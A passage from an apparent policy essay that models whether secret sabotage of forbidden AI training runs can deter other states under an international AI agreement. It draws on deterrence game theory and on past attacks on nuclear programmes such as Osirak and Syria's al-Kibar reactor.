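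Its answer depends on how likely covert action is to be exposed. If exposure is very likely, leaders avoid covert action, so the audience attributes an unexplained success to luck. If exposure is unlikely, the absence of evidence doesn't reassure the audience, and it punishes the leader on circumstantial evidence alone. Joseph and Malis give the example of Bulgaria in 1950, where the government foiled a coup plot, inferred that the American ambassador was involved and declared him unwelcome. To their knowledge, historians have still found no evidence that the United States took part.

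Suspicion of covert sabotage harms a leader who needs to look innocent to an audience judging the leader's scruples. But it helps the enforcer of an AI agreement, because onlookers want to know about enforcement and the enforcer needs them to expect punishment. A state that wants both to look innocent and to deter violators will struggle when the same governments make up both audiences, as the members of an agreement probably would.

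Joseph and Malis's "cover story" may partly solve this problem. A government takes an open action that it privately expects to fail, alongside a covert one that it expects to work, so that the audience will credit the open action with the result. Their main case is Guatemala in 1954, when the United States combined a secret CIA operation against President Jacobo Arbenz with shipping embargoes and protests through the Organization of American States. An enforcer could announce modest trade sanctions against a violator and secretly ruin the violator's training run. Onlookers would learn that the regime responds to violations, and they might think the sanctions had crippled the project.

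But onlookers would have learned about the sanctions, not the sabotage, so the open part of the response would provide nearly all of the deterrence. An onlooker that could get around the sanctions, for example because it already owned its chips, would have little reason to expect its own project to fail.

### When silence looks like impunity

In the last row of the table, the onlooker knows of a violation and sees no response. Suppose it believes that an enforcing regime would punish openly half the time and secretly the other half. The chance of seeing no response under such a regime is 1 − 0.8/2, or 0.6, because the regime may have punished the violation secretly or not at all. Under a lax regime the chance is 1. Seeing no response therefore lowers *m* from 0.3 to about 0.20, and *mq* to 0.16, even if the enforcer has just carried out a successful secret operation.

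Libicki describes the same ambiguity when a state is slow to retaliate. A lack of will, capability or pretext can explain its inactivity, and attackers cannot tell a state with no deterrence policy from one that is still preparing its response. When sabotage is secret, an onlooker must also consider that the state may already have responded.

The damage depends on what the onlooker expected to see. If it thought an enforcing regime would always act in secret, it would learn nothing from silence, and *m* would stay at 0.3. If it expected every punishment to be public, *m* would fall to about 0.08. Each secret operation therefore does more damage under an agreement that promises public enforcement. The MIRI draft requires a public statement for every protective action, so a government that takes this requirement seriously will infer from the absence of a statement that no action was taken.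 The draft's security exception weakens this inference, but only because it also weakens the promise of public enforcement.

Secrecy can do harm even when the onlooker sees the project fail. The calculation for a failed project assumed that an enforcing regime would work only by secret sabotage, so that nobody was expecting a statement. If the onlooker expects half of all punishments to be open, a failure with no statement has a likelihood ratio of

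(*q*/2 + (1 − *q*) × *r*) / *r*.

At an ordinary failure rate of 0.3, the ratio is about 1.53, compared with 2.87 before, and *mq* reaches only 0.32, so the onlooker now violates. At a rate of 0.6, the ratio drops below 1, to about 0.87, and *m* falls from 0.30 to 0.27. The onlooker thinks enforcement is less likely after watching the project collapse, even though the enforcer destroyed it. With these values, *m* falls whenever the ordinary failure rate is above one half, and the failure deters only if the rate is below about 0.19.

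The same formula applies to leaks. If the onlooker believes that half of all secret operations come to light within a few years, an operation that stays hidden for that long will look like one that never took place, so keeping it secret hurts the enforcer's reputation.

### Which assumptions matter

Two of the conclusions hold for any numbers, provided that the onlooker revises its beliefs consistently and has no other source of information. First, if the onlooker would see the same thing under either regime, what it sees cannot change *m*. Second, if an enforcing regime would sometimes punish in view, seeing no punishment after a known violation must lower *m* at least slightly. Whether *m* changes enough to alter the onlooker's decision depends on the numbers chosen.

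The size of the loss matters most. A loss of 100 against a gain of 40 leaves a punished violator 60 worse off than if it had complied. Sabotage alone may cause a smaller loss, which is why the onlooker in the earlier example went ahead unless it put the chance of sabotage above about 83 per cent. If an enforcing regime punishes eight violations in ten, the chance stays below that threshold even when everyone knows that the regime enforces, so publicity would not make sabotage deter a state with those stakes.

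The result also depends heavily on the assumption that sabotage always works. If half of the attempts did no damage, the true chance of loss under an enforcing regime would be 0.4, exactly the level at which the onlooker is indifferent between complying and violating. The onlooker would then be willing to violate if it had any doubt about enforcement.

Another assumption of the model is that the enforcer never sabotages a compliant project. The onlooker is deterred only by the extra risk that comes with violation, so the risk of mistaken punishment must be subtracted. Libicki thinks that punishing the innocent harms deterrence more than letting the guilty escape. Suppose the enforcer wrongly sabotages one compliant project in ten, with the same loss to its owner. The extra risk from violating is then *m* × (0.8 − 0.1). In the case where three in ten projects fail anyway, this is 0.39, and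 the onlooker that had just decided to comply goes back to violating.

Enforcers may make such mistakes more often when they act in secret. Libicki worries that an intelligence agency may overstate its certainty if it doesn't have to defend its findings in public. He adds that secret retaliation tempts states to act on weak evidence of who was responsible, because an innocent victim has no obvious reason to suspect them.

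The assumption that the onlooker expects the same treatment as the violator matters less. If the onlooker expected a lower *q* for its own project, it would be harder to deter under every degree of secrecy, but each degree would be just as informative.

### Reputation needs a visible history

So far the enforcer has been a fixed type, either diligent or lax. Economists have also studied enforcers that can choose to punish to influence later challengers. Their standard example is a chain store that faces possible competitors in one town after another. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, describe the puzzle as posed by the game theorist Reinhard Selten. A competitor gets 0 if it stays out, *b* (a number between 0 and 1) if it enters and the store accepts, and *b* − 1 if it enters and the store starts a price war. The store gets more than 1 if the competitor stays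 out, 0 if it accepts entry and −1 if it fights.

Selten showed that if everyone knows the payoffs and the number of towns, every competitor enters and the store never fights. In the last town, the store has no later entrants to deter, so it accepts entry. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the second-to-last town would deter no one either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. This result is called the chain-store paradox because common sense suggests that the store should fight the first few entrants to frighten off the rest.

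Kreps and Wilson resolved it by supposing that competitors see a low probability that the store is "strong", meaning that it benefits from fighting. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early, because backing down even once would show everyone that it is not strong. Under their rule, a competitor stays out when the probability of a strong store exceeds *b* raised to the power of the number of towns remaining, including its own. In their worked example, that probability is one in ten and *b* is one half. With these values and twenty towns, the first seventeen competitors would stay out and the eighteenth would be the first to challenge the store.

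All of this depends on the explicit assumption that each competitor observes every earlier move. If price wars were secret, an ordinary store would always accept entry, because no later competitor would know if it had fought. Each competitor would face only the one-in-ten chance that the store is strong and would expect to gain 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4, by entering, so all twenty would enter. A strong store would fight and win all twenty price wars without deterring any competitor.

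Secrecy therefore keeps onlookers from learning of the punishment and also removes one reason to punish. Even a government with little interest in enforcement may punish an early violation if others will see it, to avoid a series of later ones. When the punishment is hidden, a government has a reason to act only if it values stopping that particular project. However, secrecy also lowers the risk of retaliation, which makes punishment more attractive.

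In a companion article, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) addressed an old objection from economists that a price war costs the aggressor money and is unlikely to drive the rival out. Like Kreps and Wilson, they answered that a firm may still find it worthwhile to fight an early entrant because of what later entrants will conclude. The same argument could justify sabotage that only delays its target, but only if states that might violate the agreement later know about it.

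Kreps and Wilson's results on learning are harsher for an enforcer than those of the onlooker model. Competitors learn nothing when nobody enters, so years of compliance would not strengthen an enforcer's reputation. If the store accepts entry even once, competitors take this as proof of weakness and never change their minds, because a strong store in this model always fights and everyone sees it. An agreement whose members expected a visible response to every violation would be in a similar position, and a single secret operation could ruin its reputation because it would look like inaction.

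They also studied a single competitor with repeated chances to enter and a reputation of its own to protect. Each side may then keep fighting in the hope that the other will give way, even if it is virtually certain at the start that both will lose in the short run. This is a serious drawback of open punishment, because a violator punished in public may retaliate to avoid looking easy to coerce.

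### How much onlookers need to know

A chain store fights its rivals alone, but the members of an agreement among many states might punish a violator together, for example by refusing to sell it chips. Economists call this community enforcement. It raises a more practical question about secrecy, which is how little information has to spread for punishment to work.

Suppose that a violator gains 40 from the violation and 10 from trade with each of nine members. It breaks even if four of them learn of the breach and cut off trade, and it loses if five do, even if the other four never find out. The members need a name and a finding that they trust, and a public list of states in breach would provide both. They don't need to know how the enforcer found the project or what the training run was for.

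The list has to describe the breach and explain that other states are refusing to trade because of it. Otherwise, a member that sees one state refuse to trade with another may mistake the refusal for an unprovoked hostile act, and may even punish the state that was enforcing the agreement. A few words in a public finding are enough to make the link between punishment and offence that Bentham asked for.

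When sabotage is secret, the other members receive no finding that a violation occurred and don't learn who committed it. They can't join in the punishment, so all of it has to come from the sabotage itself. If they hear rumours that a state has cheated, but not which one, they can't direct a penalty at it. Their only remaining sanction is to stop complying themselves, which punishes every member and destroys the agreement.

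An enforcer that wants to protect its methods could still publish its finding that the violator broke the cap, without mentioning the sabotage. Other members could then add penalties of their own. But unless some of those penalties followed quickly, onlookers would see a known violation with no visible response, as in the last row of the table.

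## Arguments that secret punishment can still support an agreement

The onlooker in the model above was hard to deter partly because it initially put the probability of enforcement at only 0.3. A government that began with more confidence in enforcement might not need to see anyone punished. Defenders of secrecy can also argue that publicity does harm, and that the governments that matter will find out anyway or could be told in confidence. They can add that a series of mysterious failures would deter others even if nobody explained them.

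### A declared threat without an example

Most people who obey a law have never seen anyone punished for breaking it. An AI agreement could likewise deter violations without visible punishment if its members paid for monitoring and for the means to disable a forbidden project.

Suppose these preparations persuade the onlooker that the regime is probably an enforcing one, so that *m* is 0.6. With the other values unchanged, the onlooker's chance of punishment, *mq*, is 0.48. This is above the cut-off of 0.4, so the onlooker complies even though the enforcer has not yet punished anyone. If every capable government reasons like this, there are no violations, and nobody has to decide whether to publicise a punishment.

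The difficulty begins with the first known violation. Suppose, as before, that the onlooker expects an enforcing regime to punish openly half the time, and that it sees no response to this violation. Its belief *m* falls to about 0.47 and *mq* to about 0.38, so it now violates the agreement, even if the enforcer has secretly destroyed the project. To keep complying after one such case, the onlooker would have needed a starting *m* above about 0.63. The minimum rises to 0.74 after two cases and 0.82 after three.

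The enforcer could limit this damage by announcing that it will usually punish violators without saying so. If the onlooker then expects only one punishment in ten to come to light, one violation with no visible punishment lowers *mq* only from 0.48 to 0.46, and *mq* falls below the cut-off only after five. This is probably the best version of the argument. But a lax regime could make the same announcement just as easily, so the announcement cannot have raised *m* to 0.6. Budgets, trained staff and exercises are better evidence, because a government that did not intend to enforce the agreement would be less likely to pay for them.

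### Publicity that spreads violations

A declared threat of punishment deters longest when onlookers hear of no violations, and an enforcer can sometimes keep violations secret. Carnegie and Carson (2018) argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations can weaken an agreement in two ways. A government that learns how many others cheat may expect less disapproval if it cheats too (the pessimism mechanism), and a government that learns of a dangerous violation may break the rules to defend itself (the threat mechanism). News of a rival's forbidden AI project could have both effects.

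The model has a violator, another member and an enforcer that knows more than the other member does. If the enforcer reveals the violation, the violator either backs down or accepts punishment, and the other member then decides whether to violate too. If the enforcer hides the violation, the other member knows only that nobody has announced one. The enforcer does best to hide the violation when exposure would not make the violator back down and would cause the other member to commit a violation it otherwise would not. Otherwise, the enforcer does best to publicise it.

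Carnegie and Carson compared this rule with how the United States handled 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes after the rules against proliferation took shape in the late 1960s. They relied heavily on declassified American documents. In five cases (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990), the United States hid what it knew. In all five, they judged that officials thought the programme was hard to reverse and that the risk of imitation was high. They classified the other eight as publicised.

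By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and that they could not make Israel give it up. They feared that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection or develop their own bombs, and that states elsewhere that could build a bomb would become less willing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", and the two governments agreed to keep Israel's status hidden. American officials also expected pressure on Brazil to fail, but they saw little danger that Argentina would respond by building a bomb, and they did not hide Brazil's programme.

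These documents are good evidence of what American officials feared, but weaker evidence that hiding the programmes worked, because nobody can observe how many other states would have sought weapons after an American announcement. The secret was also incomplete. Egypt's president warned publicly of a possible Israeli arsenal in 1960, and the *New York Times* reported on the weapons in 1970. Kissinger hoped to keep the arsenal from becoming an established fact, which did not require keeping everyone ignorant of it.

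Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that hiding violations can do harm in the long term. If members know that an enforcer sometimes hides violations, they may suspect hidden violations where there are none, and arm themselves in response. The enforcer cannot credibly promise to reveal everything, because it will want to break the promise as soon as it finds a violation that it cannot reverse and that others would copy. The discovery of Iraq's nuclear progress after the 1991 Gulf War exposed one such concealment. Carnegie and Carson think such fears may partly explain why the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, gained stronger powers in the following years.

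The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued in *Über die Präventivwirkung des Nichtwissens* ("On the Preventive Effect of Not Knowing", 1968) that a society that uncovered every deviation would ruin its own norms. Opp reconstructs the argument in *The Beneficial and Unintended Consequences of False Beliefs about Norm Violation*. At first, people accept a norm, believe that violations are rare and seldom have to punish anyone. When they learn that violations are common, they become less attached to the norm and less likely to follow it, and punishing everyone who breaks it becomes burdensome.

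Some experimental evidence supports the first part of this. Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut (2015), in *Lifting the veil of ignorance*, had 466 people throw a die and paid them according to the number they reported. Lying spread among people who learned that others had lied. Since there was no threat of punishment, this result cannot have come from a lower estimate of the chance of being punished.

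Opp doubts that exposing violations always weakens a norm. He would expect news of widespread fare-dodging to encourage more of it, but he thinks the exposure of child abuse by clergy around 2010 strengthened the norm against it. He attributes the difference to how useful people think the norm is. On this view, governments that consider superintelligence a grave danger might respond to an exposed violation by demanding stricter enforcement. But learning that others have abused children gives nobody a reason to do the same, whereas a state threatened by a rival's AI project may think it needs one of its own, even if it considers the norm useful.

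Ignorance can also make inspectors careless. In *Does ignorance promote norm compliance?*, Groeber and Rauhut (2009) modelled inspectors who are rewarded for each violation they detect. Inspectors who believe that hidden violations are rare put less effort into looking for them, so the chance of detection falls and violations increase. Groeber and Rauhut conclude that ignorance seems to help when group members enforce a norm themselves, but does harm when rewarded third parties enforce it. An AI agreement might rely on both kinds of enforcement. An enforcer that hides a violation will stay alert, but other members' intelligence services may believe there are few violations to find and move their analysts to other work.

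### Hidden violations and hidden punishments

Carnegie and Carson, like Popitz, give reasons for hiding violations. Covert sabotage also hides the punishment, and their reasons don't apply to that. Popitz, as quoted by the German site Blog der Republik, wrote that punishment can keep its social effect only while the majority does not get what it deserves. This is a reason to punish few offenders, but not to hide their punishment.

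The onlooker that starts with *m* at 0.6 shows how much this distinction matters.

| What the onlooker learns of | *mq* | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The violation and the punishment | 0.80 | Complies |
| Neither | 0.48 | Complies |
| The violation only | 0.38 | Violates |
| The punishment only | Uncertain; it may look like an attack on a rival | Uncertain |

Hiding both the violation and the sabotage can preserve an existing belief in enforcement but cannot create one. It also leaves the enforcer exposed to any leak that reveals the violation without the sabotage. Revealing both is better in the table, but the table leaves out the threat mechanism, in which news of a rival's project may increase what the onlooker expects to gain from its own.

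That effect would have to be large to make secrecy the better choice. The model's loss of 100 consists of the forfeited gain of 40 and a further cost of 60. If that further cost stays the same, the onlooker complies as long as

*G* < 60 × *mq* / (1 − *mq*).

An onlooker that learns of neither the violation nor the punishment complies if its gain from breaking the agreement is below about 55. Suppose instead that it learns of both, but assumes, as in an earlier example, that even under a lax regime one power would attack a rival's forbidden project in two cases out of ten. Its *mq* is then about 0.69, and it complies if its gain is below about 131. If its gain was 40 before it learned of the violation, the news would have to more than triple that gain, to above about 131, before the onlooker broke the agreement.

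Carnegie and Carson's rule also gives little reason to hide successful sabotage. They advise concealment only when the enforcer can't reverse the violation. In their model, the violation is reversed because the violator backs down. But ruining a training run also removes the immediate danger, so onlookers have less reason to arm themselves. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when the sabotage has failed and the forbidden project continues.

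Sabotage that only delays a project is an intermediate case. If the violator will probably still have a working model in two years, an enforcer that announces the sabotage warns the violator's rivals that they have two years to catch up. The enforcer might reasonably wait to announce it until the project has been stopped for good, as long as nobody else finds the project first.

### Onlookers with good intelligence services

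Perhaps sabotage can deter other states without the public knowing about it. Few states could carry out a forbidden training run, and those that could will tend to have capable intelligence services. If they can detect the sabotage for themselves, the enforcer can deter them while sparing the violator a public humiliation that might force it to retaliate.

Governments do seem to communicate this way. Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *Covert Communication*, argue that states can use covert action to convey their intentions, and mention Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia as an episode that suggests this. Their main cases are Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan. According to O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, they give three reasons an observer might take covert action seriously. Covert action uses up resources the state cannot recover, risks escalation, and exposes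 the leader to trouble at home.

O'Rourke found their case largely persuasive, but pointed out that an open intervention usually involves more of all three costs, so a state that acts in secret might look less determined. She counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only 6 overt ones. She found that in most of the covert cases, American leaders did not invade because the stakes were too low to justify sending troops.

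According to O'Rourke, Carson and Yarhi-Milo reply that whether a covert act shows resolve depends on what else the leader could have done. If an open attack was not an option, observers will compare the covert act with diplomacy or doing nothing, and will see it as a sign of resolve. This would apply to an enforcer facing a nuclear-armed violator. Secret sabotage of a weak state is harder to read this way, since observers know that the enforcer could have punished that state openly at little risk.

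O'Rourke also asked how an audience can know that a covert act is a signal, since states have many other reasons for secrecy. Even if an intelligence service traced a ruined training run to the enforcer, it would need access to the enforcer's deliberations to know whether the motive was enforcement or rivalry, and those deliberations are probably harder to reach than a datacentre.

Even when the onlooker has excellent intelligence, it can work against the enforcer. Suppose the onlooker knows of the violation and its intelligence service detects half of all secret sabotage. If *m* starts at 0.6 and the service detects the operation, *mq* rises to 0.8. If the service misses it, *mq* falls to 0.38, as it would if the onlooker had expected half of all punishments to be public. A service that detects nine operations in ten will seldom miss one, but when it does, its government will be more confident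 that nothing happened, and *mq* will fall to about 0.24.

The states most likely to violate the agreement later may not be the ones that would know about a secret punishment. The United States and China have the most advanced AI industries and large intelligence services, so each would have a good chance of detecting the other's operations. A medium-sized state with a few large datacentres may know its neighbours well but have no sources inside a violator's laboratory on another continent. In the nuclear cases, the United States knew more than most other governments about which states were building what. In 1970, according to the *New York Times* report that Carnegie and Carson quote, American officials worried particularly about how India, Japan and Sweden would react to Israel's bomb. All three were technically capable and far from the Middle East, and similar states could be important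 to an AI agreement.

Governments that do know about the sabotage may also keep it to themselves. A roundtable from the scholarly forum ISSF on Carson's book *Secret Wars* describes covert interventions as "open secrets" that even enemies sometimes decline to acknowledge, for fear of escalation. This restraint helps two rivals avoid a war, but a third state that depends on one of them for information may never learn what happened.

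### Confidential notice to members

An enforcer could tell other members in confidence what it had done, instead of relying on their intelligence services to find out. It would report to a treaty body that a state had broken the cap and that the enforcer had disabled the project, and the body would inform the other governments. Under the MIRI draft, members could be notified this way while the enforcer delays its public statement.

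Governments often want to report a violation but hold back because the evidence would reveal how they collected it. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation with a good confidentiality system can analyse sensitive information and act on it without releasing it widely. The book opens with the war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, where proof sometimes depended on satellite photographs or intercepted messages held by national intelligence agencies.

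A related article, *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The IAEA gained other powers after the Gulf War, so better protection may not be the only cause. These states were sharing what they knew about other states' violations, whereas an enforcer that reports its own sabotage has to admit to an attack, which it may find much harder.

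Confidential notice restores most of what secrecy takes away from members who trust the notice. They learn that a violation occurred, who committed it and that someone responded, so they can add their own penalties. The United States did something similar with South Korea's nuclear programme in 1975. It avoided openly criticising an ally, but it quietly consulted potential nuclear suppliers, threatened to withhold loans and military aid, and let officials leak the story to newspapers. South Korea suspended its formal weapons programme in December 1976. Carnegie and Carson count private contacts with other governments as a form of publicity, so some of their evidence for publicity also supports selective disclosure.

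How the body informs its members also matters, because if it briefs each government separately, none of them can be sure that the others know. If a member fears that a rival will start its own project as insurance, it would want to know that the rival has heard the same news. A closed meeting of all the members would solve this, although a larger audience makes a leak more likely.

States outside the agreement, which may include some of the most likely violators, would not hear about secret punishments. Governments that join later would not know about earlier cases either, unless the body kept a record and showed it to them. Within member states, the company executives and researchers who propose a forbidden project may never learn about punishments that their own foreign ministry knows about.

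The enforcer has good reasons to refuse to notify the treaty body. The violator may sit on that body or have allies there, so a notice could confirm who attacked it and help it repair the weakness that the sabotage exploited. If the United States or China broke the MIRI agreement, a notice to its Executive Council would go to the violator itself. A leak could also bring demands for retaliation, which secrecy was supposed to prevent.

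Members may not believe the notice either. A government loses nothing by claiming responsibility for a failed training run, even one it did not sabotage. *The Disclosure Dilemma* warns that relying on intelligence from a few well-informed states gives those states subtle influence. Members may also suspect that an enforcer is using the treaty body to justify attacks on its competitors.

Sealed notices would make it harder for an enforcer to claim credit for a failure it did not cause. The enforcer would deposit a dated description of its operation with the body before the run failed, and the body would open it afterwards. An enforcer could cheat by depositing a notice against every project it knew of and having the body open only those for projects that failed, so the body would have to tell members how many unopened notices it held. The notices would not prove that the target had broken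 the cap. Members would still need evidence of that from inspectors or from more than one intelligence service.

### Discouragement by unexplained failure

Sabotage might deter others even if nobody learns of it. If forbidden projects keep failing, other governments may decide that such projects are a waste of money, which would be deterrence by denial.

In an earlier example, the onlooker stood to gain 10 from a successful run and lose 2 from a failed one, so it went ahead unless it thought the chance of failure was above about 83 per cent. Suppose it estimates that chance from the projects it has heard about, using the mathematician Laplace's rule for small numbers of cases, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After four failures and no successes, the estimate is 5/6, exactly at the threshold. A fifth failure raises it to 6/7, or about 86 per cent,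 and the onlooker gives up.

If one project had succeeded, it would take ten failures to deter the onlooker. Two failures would be enough if no project had succeeded and a failed run cost 5 instead of 2. Unexplained failures therefore discourage others most when projects are expensive, others hear about nearly all the failures and no project succeeds. Governments might well abandon a technology under those conditions without suspecting sabotage.

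But the onlooker also has to believe that whatever ruined the other projects would ruin its own. Suppose that after five failures it thinks there is an even chance that the victims were bad engineers, in which case its own team would fail only 30 per cent of the time. Its estimate of its own risk then drops from 86 to about 58 per cent, and it goes ahead. Governments with strong AI industries are especially likely to reason like this, and they are also most able to complete a forbidden run.

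Incompetence is a less convincing explanation for failure when the sabotaged teams have little in common. If five experienced teams in different countries fail in different ways, an onlooker may conclude that the task is very hard or that someone is interfering. But if all five used the same smuggled chips, the onlooker will probably blame the chips and buy better ones.

The onlooker could also compare forbidden projects with permitted ones. If one permitted run in ten fails, and forbidden runs are equally difficult and fail independently, the probability that five out of five forbidden runs would fail by chance is one in 100,000. The onlooker could infer both the sabotage and the reason for it without direct evidence. In practice, forbidden runs would be more likely to fail even without sabotage, because they would be larger and would have to stay hidden. If half of them failed without sabotage,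 five failures in a row would happen by chance about 3 per cent of the time. That is still suspicious, but a confident government might explain it away.

An enforcer would need time to build up such a record. Five failures would mean that governments had chosen to break the agreement five times. The violators would also try to hide their failures, so the onlooker would probably hear of only some of them. Even a well-known record could stop discouraging violations if a cheaper training method persuaded everyone that the old failures no longer mattered.

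### Conditions for success

| Argument | Conditions under which it succeeds |
|---|---|
| A declared threat is enough | Onlookers already think enforcement likely and learn of few unanswered violations |
| Exposing violations spreads them | The enforcer cannot reverse the violation, others would copy it and the secret is likely to hold |
| Onlookers will find out | The likeliest violators can detect the sabotage and understand the reason for it |
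| Members can learn in confidence | The enforcer trusts the treaty body, members trust its notices and the likeliest violators are members |
| Unexplained failures discourage others | Onlookers hear of many failures and almost no successes, and expect to fare no better |

An enforcer can't easily meet all of these conditions for the same onlooker. A declared threat works best on governments that know of no violations, whereas unexplained failures discourage only governments that have heard of several forbidden projects. But the enforcer could brief the members that would probably discover the violation anyway, and rely on the declared threat for states that know little. This would fail if a poorly informed state learned of the violation but not of the sabotage. News of a forbidden project can come from a defector, a chip smuggler or a satellite photograph, while only a few officials in the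 enforcing state may know why the project stopped.

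## Sabotaged weapons programmes and what other states could see

No state has punished another for breaking an AI agreement, so the closest historical evidence comes from attacks on weapons programmes, mostly nuclear ones. A nuclear programme, like a forbidden training run, is expensive and technically difficult, and few states can attempt one. Nearly all states have also signed a treaty that restricts such programmes. Governments have attacked one another's programmes since the Second World War, both secretly and openly.

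Nuclear programmes also tend to fail without sabotage. Rovner and colleagues note that most countries that started one never built a weapon, and think a key reason is that political support is hard to sustain through years of research. A state that hears of another's stalled nuclear programme can therefore easily attribute it to causes other than sabotage, as it could with a failed training run.

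| Target | Date of action | When outsiders learned of it | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor parts for Iraq, in France | 1979 | At once, though not who did it | None |
| A scientist working for Iraq | 1980 | At once, though not who did it | None |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq | June 1981 | At once | Israel, at once |
| Nuclear simulations, probably Iranian (fast16) | About 2005 | April 2026 | None |
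| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | September 2007 | The raid at once; official word on the target in April 2008 | Israel, March 2018 |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran (Stuxnet) | From autumn 2007 | 2010; press reports named the authors in 2012 | None |
| North Korean missile tests | Reportedly from the mid-2010s | Press reports in 2017 | None |
| Nuclear sites in Iran | June 2025 | At once | Israel and the United States, at once |
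| Data centres in the Gulf | March 2026 | At once | An open attack; Iran threatened more a month later |

Nine attacks are too few to support general conclusions, and they are not independent. Israel carried out or reportedly took part in at least five of them, and Iran was the certain or probable target of three. The list also leaves out any sabotage that has stayed secret, and until April 2026 it would have left out fast16. If saboteurs ruined a programme and its own engineers took the blame, historians will have recorded it as an ordinary failure.

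Successful deterrence is even harder to find. A government that considers a weapons programme and drops the idea out of fear has no reason to announce it, and its officials may not have recorded why they dropped it. The lack of a recorded reaction is therefore only weak evidence that nobody reacted. Statistical studies of nuclear restraint cover many more states and can partly make up for this, but case studies are better for establishing who knew what, and when.

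### Iraq before and after Osirak

Israel's campaign against Iraq's nuclear programme began in secret. Rovner and colleagues write that in 1979 Israel reportedly sabotaged a reactor core bound for Iraq while it was in a French port. The following year, someone killed a scientist working on the programme. Nobody claimed responsibility for either attack. In June 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government acknowledged the raid and said it had set a precedent.

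The first two attacks evidently did not make Iraq give up, since it still had a reactor for Israel to bomb in 1981. Other states also learned very little from them. Outsiders could see that somebody wanted to obstruct Iraq, but nobody had told them who, or what Iraq would have had to do differently. Begin's government made both clear for the 1981 raid, which is therefore much closer to open punishment.

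But the precedent concerned threats to Israel, not treaty breaches. Pakistan and South Africa also had secret nuclear weapons programmes around this time, and the United States kept quiet about both, according to Carnegie and Carson. Neither state was an enemy of Israel in the way Iraq was, so neither had much reason to think Begin's warning was meant for it.

Syria was in that position, but it later built a reactor. In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American intelligence officials said that construction began in about 2001 and that Syria's nuclear cooperation with North Korea began perhaps in 1997. Begin's warning may have deterred Syria for the sixteen years before that cooperation began, or Syria may simply have had no supplier. Syria built the reactor in a canyon in a remote desert and added thin outer walls and a false roof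 to disguise the building's shape. Fear of an air raid could explain these precautions, but so could Syria's intention to hide the reactor from the IAEA, to which it was required to declare it.

Iraq continued its nuclear work in secret, and the extent of its progress became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. Throughout the 1980s, most observers would therefore have seen the destruction of Osirak but not Iraq's recovery. In Bentham's terms, the apparent punishment was larger than the real one, which should have helped Israel deter others. This advantage was partly luck, and it depended on the United States hiding what it knew about Iraq.

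### Syria's reactor and seven months of silence

The raid on Syria's reactor is the best case for comparing secrecy with publicity, because it went from secret to fully acknowledged over ten years. American officials had suspected for some time that Syria and North Korea were working together, but in autumn 2006 they still could not tell what the building near al-Kibar was for. According to Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*, Meir Dagan, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, told the national security adviser at the White House in April 2007 that it was a reactor. Israel destroyed it on 6 September, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

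| Date | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | The White House | Israel's evidence of a reactor |
| 6 September 2007 | The public | Syria's claim that it had driven off Israeli aircraft |
| September and October 2007 | 22 members of Congress | That Israel had destroyed a reactor |
| From September 2007 | North Korea and the other states in talks on its programme | American concern about its nuclear dealings with Syria |
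| 24 April 2008 | The rest of Congress, the IAEA, reporters and other governments | The American evidence that the target was a reactor |
| 21 March 2018 | The public | Israel's confirmation, with film and documents |

Syria was the first to comment on the 2007 strike, announcing within hours that its air defences had repelled an incursion, according to The World's *Israel admits 2007 strike on Syria reactor, warns Iran about nukes* (2018). It did not mention a reactor and has always denied that there was one. Israel censored its own media, but outsiders widely believed it was responsible, according to DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* (2018).

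Syria itself then helped to conceal the attack. On 10 October it blew up the remains of the building. By the end of the month it had buried the debris, and it later built a new structure on top. The American officials thought that North Korean advisers had probably helped to assess the damage. If so, North Korea, Syria's supplier, knew almost immediately what Israel had hit. Governments with no part in the project had to rely on press speculation or their own intelligence services.

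The United States kept quiet for 231 days because it feared a war. A senior official said in the April briefing that Syria would have felt great pressure to retaliate if the facts had become public and other sources had confirmed them. Silence let the Syrian government pretend that little had happened, and Syria did not retaliate. This is evidence that secrecy can help prevent retaliation, although nobody can know what Syria would have done after an open announcement.

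Friendly governments also had to wait. On 25 April 2008 the State Department sent all its embassies a cable, *Syria's clandestine nuclear program*, with an account to give host governments that asked. The department wrote that the United States had delayed sharing the information to prevent conflict. So the United States did not brief its allies widely in confidence during those seven months, even though it had the evidence, a large diplomatic service and an obvious interest in showing them what had happened to a violator.

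American officials could easily have justified their delay under the MIRI draft's security exception, and Israel might have tried to justify its silence of more than ten years the same way. But the Americans said they were worried about retaliation, not about protecting a method of attack.

### The American disclosure of April 2008

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued on 24 April, accused Syria of building the reactor without informing the IAEA. It did not name an attacker, saying only that the reactor was damaged beyond repair on 6 September. Officials attributed the raid to Israel when they briefed reporters. The State Department let its embassies quote the White House statement on the record but treated the fuller account, which also named Israel, as background.

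In that fuller account, the department said that Israel had decided to act without seeking American consent because it regarded the reactor as a threat to its existence. Other governments could learn from the two documents that a state had broken its obligations to the IAEA and had then lost its reactor to a hostile neighbour acting in self-defence. A government thinking of breaking the same rules would want to know which of these facts had led to the bombing, because if it was the neighbour's hostility, a violator with friendlier neighbours would be safe.

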